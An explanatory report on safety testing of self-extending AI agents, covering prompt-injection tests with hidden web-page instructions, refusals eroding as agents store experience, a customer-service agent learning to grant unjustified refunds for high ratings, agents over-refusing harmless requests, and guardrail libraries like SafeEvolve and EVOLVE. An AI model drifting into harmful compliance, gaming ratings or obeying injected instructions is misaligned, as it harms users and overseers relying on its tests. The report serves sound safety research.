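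Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents can also become safer by changing themselves. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and edit the file that holds their basic instructions. They then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested each with 30 web pages that contained hidden or deceptive instructions. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 with Qwen3-32B and from one to zero with MiniMax-M2.1. The agents may have learned caution from Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. The same process could have made them less safe on a site full of bad advice.

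### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Alita's separate Conda environments prevent version conflicts, but they are not a security barrier. A program in one normally has the same access to files and the internet as any other program the user runs. The archive tool could still overwrite files elsewhere on the computer, and a malicious tool from GitHub could send out the user's contracts.

A sandbox does restrict this access, so it helps protect against faults that tests and reviewers miss. If the archive tool can write to only one folder, the hostile file can't replace the list of user accounts. Shao and colleagues recommend sandboxes with strict limits on computing power, memory, files and network access, but they didn't test them.

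A sandbox can't prevent every kind of harm. The tool that makes two folders identical must be able to delete files, so it could delete the wrong ones in the folder it is allowed to change. Lin and colleagues also argue that a sandbox can't stop an agent from combining permitted tools in a harmful way, such as reading a private file with one and emailing it with another.

Limiting each tool's permissions reduces some of these risks. A tool that extracts text needs to read a document, but it doesn't need internet access. Without that access, malicious code hidden in the tool couldn't send the document anywhere itself. But the limits have to apply outside the agent's own program, or an agent with a general command line could run the same code without them. Shao's team also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but its experiments don't show how much either measure would help.

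Code scanning has some test results, and they are discouraging. Hermes's scanner missed nearly everything, and Shao and colleagues proposed scanning new tools for known weaknesses without trying it. A better scanner would help, but a large library needs a very good one. If one new tool in five is vulnerable, as in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, and the faults are independent, the chance that a library of ten tools contains at least one vulnerable tool is:

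1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

If 20% of tools are vulnerable and a scanner finds half of those, which the agent replaces with safe ones, the chance that at least one of ten tools is vulnerable is still 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Scanning also can't detect careless use, because it checks the tool before anyone knows the next task.

The best-tested approach combines records of origin with checks both when the agent saves a skill and when it uses one. Mao and colleagues built such a system, called SafeEvolve, and tried it on OpenClaw. It works as follows:

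1. When the agent writes a skill, a model reads it together with its history: where it came from, how it has changed, and what happened when the agent used it.
2. The model gives the skill a risk score and marks any unsafe passages. A second component can delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything.
3. The system keeps the edited skill only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, it stores the original with its risk score attached.
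4. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by how useful and how risky they are.
5. If a task ends in harm, the system records this against every skill that the agent retrieved for it. It removes a skill once the evidence against it reaches a set limit.

With SafeEvolve, the share of harmless new-session tasks in which the agent caused harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, which on a set of 75 tasks would be a drop from 16 to about three. The agent retrieved unsafe skills in 8.7% of cases, down from 35.3%. This is good evidence for the combination, but the headline figures don't show how much the records of origin contribute on their own.

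The system also made the agent less useful in new sessions, because removing an unsafe passage sometimes removed a step that later tasks needed. A second version tries each edited skill on a few harmless tasks before replacing the original. It reduced harm by 16.0 points, compared with 17.3 for the first version, and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

Checking a tool before it is reused is especially important for faults like the one in the archive tool, because the only archive the agent has to open when it first writes the tool is harmless. A record of the tool's origin would show that the agent has never used it on a file from an unknown sender, which gives a reviewer good reason to check how the tool handles file names before the agent runs it again.

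## What can a safety test say about an agent that keeps extending itself?

A safety test on the day before the agent wrote its archive tool couldn't have found the fault, because the tool didn't exist yet. The general argument has four steps:

1. A safety test examines an agent in its present state, meaning its current model, memory, tools and workflow.
2. A self-extending agent will later have tools, notes and procedures that it lacks today.
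3. Some of these could change what the agent can do or which requests it refuses.
4. Today's result may therefore not hold later.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the conclusion follows if the third is true. That depends on what the test measures. A capability test measures whether an agent could do something dangerous if it tried, such as breaking into a protected computer. A refusal test measures whether the agent agrees to try.

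### Does a generous test already cover future tools?

The best defense of one-time capability tests is that a model able to write a tool already has the capability the tool provides. If an agent could write a password-cracking program next month, it could also write one during the test, as long as the testers let it run code and give it enough time. Suppose an agent that already has a tool can do a task on a budget of B, and writing the tool uses b. Without the tool, the agent can do the same task on a budget of B + b, so a test with at least that budget also covers the later agent.

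This defense is more convincing for newer models, which seem to need less help from the harness. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 beat the game with a minimal, vision-only harness.

But the defense assumes that the model can write the tool itself, and an agent may find tools online that it couldn't write. Alita doesn't need to know how to write text-recognition software if it can download some. Testers can give the agent web access, but it will only find code that exists on the day of the test. An ordinary agent also gains abilities when someone installs a new program for it, but that person can decide to test the agent again. A self-extending agent may install a program without anyone noticing.

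A stronger model can also supply the tools. GPT-4o-mini answered 48 GAIA questions with tools borrowed from Alita and 36 without them. The tools may have suited those questions unusually well, but a test of GPT-4o-mini alone would have missed the gain. Someone with access to the stronger model could usually ask it to do the whole task. Borrowed tools are therefore most worrying when the stronger model would refuse a harmful task but would still write harmless-looking programs that help with it.

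An agent that works for months also gets many more chances to succeed. Suppose a model writes a difficult tool successfully once in 50 attempts. A test with ten attempts has an 18% chance of including a success (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An agent that tries once in each of 200 tasks has a 98% chance, and if it saves the tool, it can reuse it later. Yunjue Agent's frozen libraries show that such accumulation can matter, since a test that stopped after about 250 questions would have underestimated the later agent. However, most of the gains from self-made tools in earlier sections were only a few points.

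Finally, a user may spend more than the testers did or use the model more skillfully. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy updates that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much.

The defense therefore works for a test with a large budget but not for a short one in an empty sandbox. Testers could strengthen the defense by letting the agent work through several hundred related tasks first, then testing it with the library it has built. A larger budget is much less useful for testing refusals, because it doesn't show how an agent will behave after experiences it hasn't had.

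### Refusals can fall as an agent gains experience

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. They asked it for harmful code before and after it spent three rounds working on SWE-bench Verified and summarizing strategies from its attempts. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. These percentages fit a set of 160 requests, which would mean a drop from 159 refusals to 87. The share of requests that led to a successful attack rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so over half of the lost refusals did not lead to one.

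*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in seven models. The agents gained experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. The success rate of those requests rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Some increases are small enough to be due to chance, but it is hard to explain all 21 that way.

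A longer prompt can also affect a model's behavior, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the success rates of harmful requests on BrowserART, a safety benchmark for web agents:

| Model | No stored experience | Stored experience | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
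| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra instructions made little difference, so the content of the memory is probably the cause. The stored notes explain how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Giving GPT-4o more notes at once made it less safe, even though each note was harmless.

Some of this change occurred because the agent became more competent, rather than more willing to do harm. Zhao and colleagues examined the household tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become unsafe, and attributed the change in 38.9% of them mainly to notes that helped it format its output correctly. Without those notes, the agent had failed at the harmful task because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark had counted the failure as safe.

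Changing the workflow can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used a system called AFlow over 20 rounds to improve a Qwen2.5-72B agent's workflow on ordinary coding problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them in a final step, which tended to favor the most detailed one. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

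Making three attempts could alone explain much of the drop. If the model had a 36.3% chance of refusing on each attempt, independently of the others, it would refuse all three only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. But a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so the match may be a coincidence.

Behavior other than refusals can also change, sometimes suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

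Liu and colleagues tested 11 newer models on 40 cases in which the agent's memory contained misleading lessons of this kind. GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in all ten customer service cases with the memory and in none without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted safely in all 40 cases, with or without the memory. The researchers designed these cases to mislead the agent, so the results don't show how often an agent would learn such lessons in ordinary work.

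Experience doesn't always make agents less safe. Liu and colleagues' OpenClaw agents became somewhat harder to attack after two days on Moltbook. All of these experiments also changed the agent's memory, instructions or workflow, so they don't show that a library containing only code would affect refusals. Skills are more likely to affect them because they contain written advice.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to test again

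OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes tools into account in its highest cybersecurity threshold, which a "tool-augmented model" can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices meet new Californian and European rules, uses nearly the same wording.

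Even when a threshold mentions tools, the test may not give a model time to build them. Some tests do, such as ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July 2026 incident, in which agents could install software and write programs. Anthropic also used ExploitGym to test Claude Mythos 5.1. But testers can learn little about a library built over months from tools made in one run, unless they carry those tools over to later runs.

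OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, partly because later harnesses may get more out of the same model. It also applies safety margins but gives no figure for them. In some cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer for increases in scale, but the company acknowledged in 2024 that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

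A margin for future harnesses would be hard to set. Instructions for making tools raised Live-SWE-agent's scores by three to five points on the full SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at the same reasoning effort. A five-point margin would have been far too small in the second case, while a 36-point margin would classify many harmless models as dangerous.

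Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis in two situations:

- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

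Both triggers concern models. An agent that doubles its tool library still runs on the same model, so Anthropic would not automatically publish a new analysis. Anthropic could choose to publish one, and its next regular report would cover the model. Incidents can also change Anthropic's assessment. After disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

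The consequences of a bad test result have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under the current policy, it instead explains in its risk reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasons. This practice would suit self-extending agents. A developer could state, for example, that an assessment assumes the agent keeps no tools between tasks, or that the agent must be retested after storing 50 new ones. The model's developer often couldn't enforce such a rule, because the tool library may be on a customer's computer. The company running the agent would have to count the changes and repeat the test.

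### How often should the test be repeated?

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That trade-off is reasonable for a model that doesn't change, but the customer service agent went wrong within ten rounds. For a self-extending agent, it makes more sense to schedule tests by the number of tasks or stored changes than by the calendar.

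The size of the test matters as well. Suppose an agent starts to act unsafely on 5% of requests, and its operator tests it after every 100 tasks:

| Requests in each test | Chance that one test finds the problem | Average number of tasks before a test finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | About 200 |
| 59 | 95% | About 55 |

The operator should test a copy of the agent and delete it afterwards. Otherwise the agent might store what it learned from the test and recognize the same requests next time.

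Waiting for the agent to correct itself doesn't seem to work. Zhao and colleagues tested their household agents every 20 steps. Safety fell early, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

### Checking and limiting what the agent stores

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, recommends checking each change when the agent stores it and again when the agent uses it. The survey argues that a change's success shows that it is useful, but not that the agent should be allowed to use it everywhere. For example, an agent may be allowed to store a web page as information without being allowed to follow instructions on that page.

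Shao and colleagues propose scanning new tools. Their proposal, which is untested, includes a similar second check. Each time the agent wants to reuse a tool, a language model judges whether the tool is safe for the new task. SafeEvolve, which checks skills at both points, greatly reduced harm.

Checking changes one at a time would probably miss the drift that Zhao and colleagues found, because each note was harmless by itself. The operator also has to test the whole agent with its accumulated memory and review every place where the agent can store something. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents saved what they learned in notes, logs, skills, Python code and the file that holds their basic instructions.

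Another option is to limit what the agent stores or how it uses its memory. The tested versions of this have helped only partly:

- Instructing SE-Agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.
- Storing examples of refusals made Zhao and colleagues' agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.
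- Retrieving fewer notes at a time reduced unsafe behavior, but the agent then has less experience to draw on.

Removing a bad entry may not be enough either. Suppose the customer service agent has noted that refunds earn high ratings and used that note to write a script that approves refunds automatically. Deleting the note leaves the script in place, and the agent may write the note again after reading its old records. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether such repairs last. To test a repair, researchers would have to remove the entry and everything the agent derived from it, let the agent continue learning, and check whether the behavior returns.

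### Can the safety checks grow too?

EVOLVE, the system in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* that builds up a library of safety checks, works roughly as follows when an agent proposes an action:

1. A language model identifies the risk and, if necessary, writes a Python program to check for it.
2. The system looks for a similar program in its library and combines the two.
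3. It runs the combined program in a sandbox.
4. A separate agent, which runs on the same language model, reviews the program for common vulnerabilities. If it finds one, the system repairs the program before storing it.

EVOLVE did better than four other safety systems on all three benchmarks, with each of four language models. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of dangerous cases found, were between 0.86 and 0.92.

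The growing library seems to contribute little to this result. When the researchers stopped the system from reusing its programs, the F1 score on one benchmark fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. When they limited it to a fixed list of risks, the score fell to 0.64. The main benefit therefore comes from working out the risk in each new situation, which a system could do without storing anything.

The review is more clearly useful. It reduced the share of vulnerable checking programs from 44.78% to 8.20% on programming tasks with DeepSeek. But a language model also counted the vulnerable programs, so the true share may be higher if that model misses the same flaws as the reviewer.

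False alarms could be a serious problem in ordinary use. The 0.91 score comes from a benchmark of 301 dangerous cases and 270 safe ones. EVOLVE's precision was 0.90, which implies it found about 277 of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged about 31 of the safe ones, or 11%. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same error rates would produce about 114 false alarms for each real danger. An operator who had to review them all might soon start approving actions without checking them.

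EVOLVE also extends itself, so a one-time test of its safety checks has the same limits as a one-time test of the agent they protect. A faulty merge could weaken a check that used to work. One remedy is to keep a fixed set of test actions, some dangerous and some harmless, outside the system's control and run every changed check on all of them before it replaces the old one.
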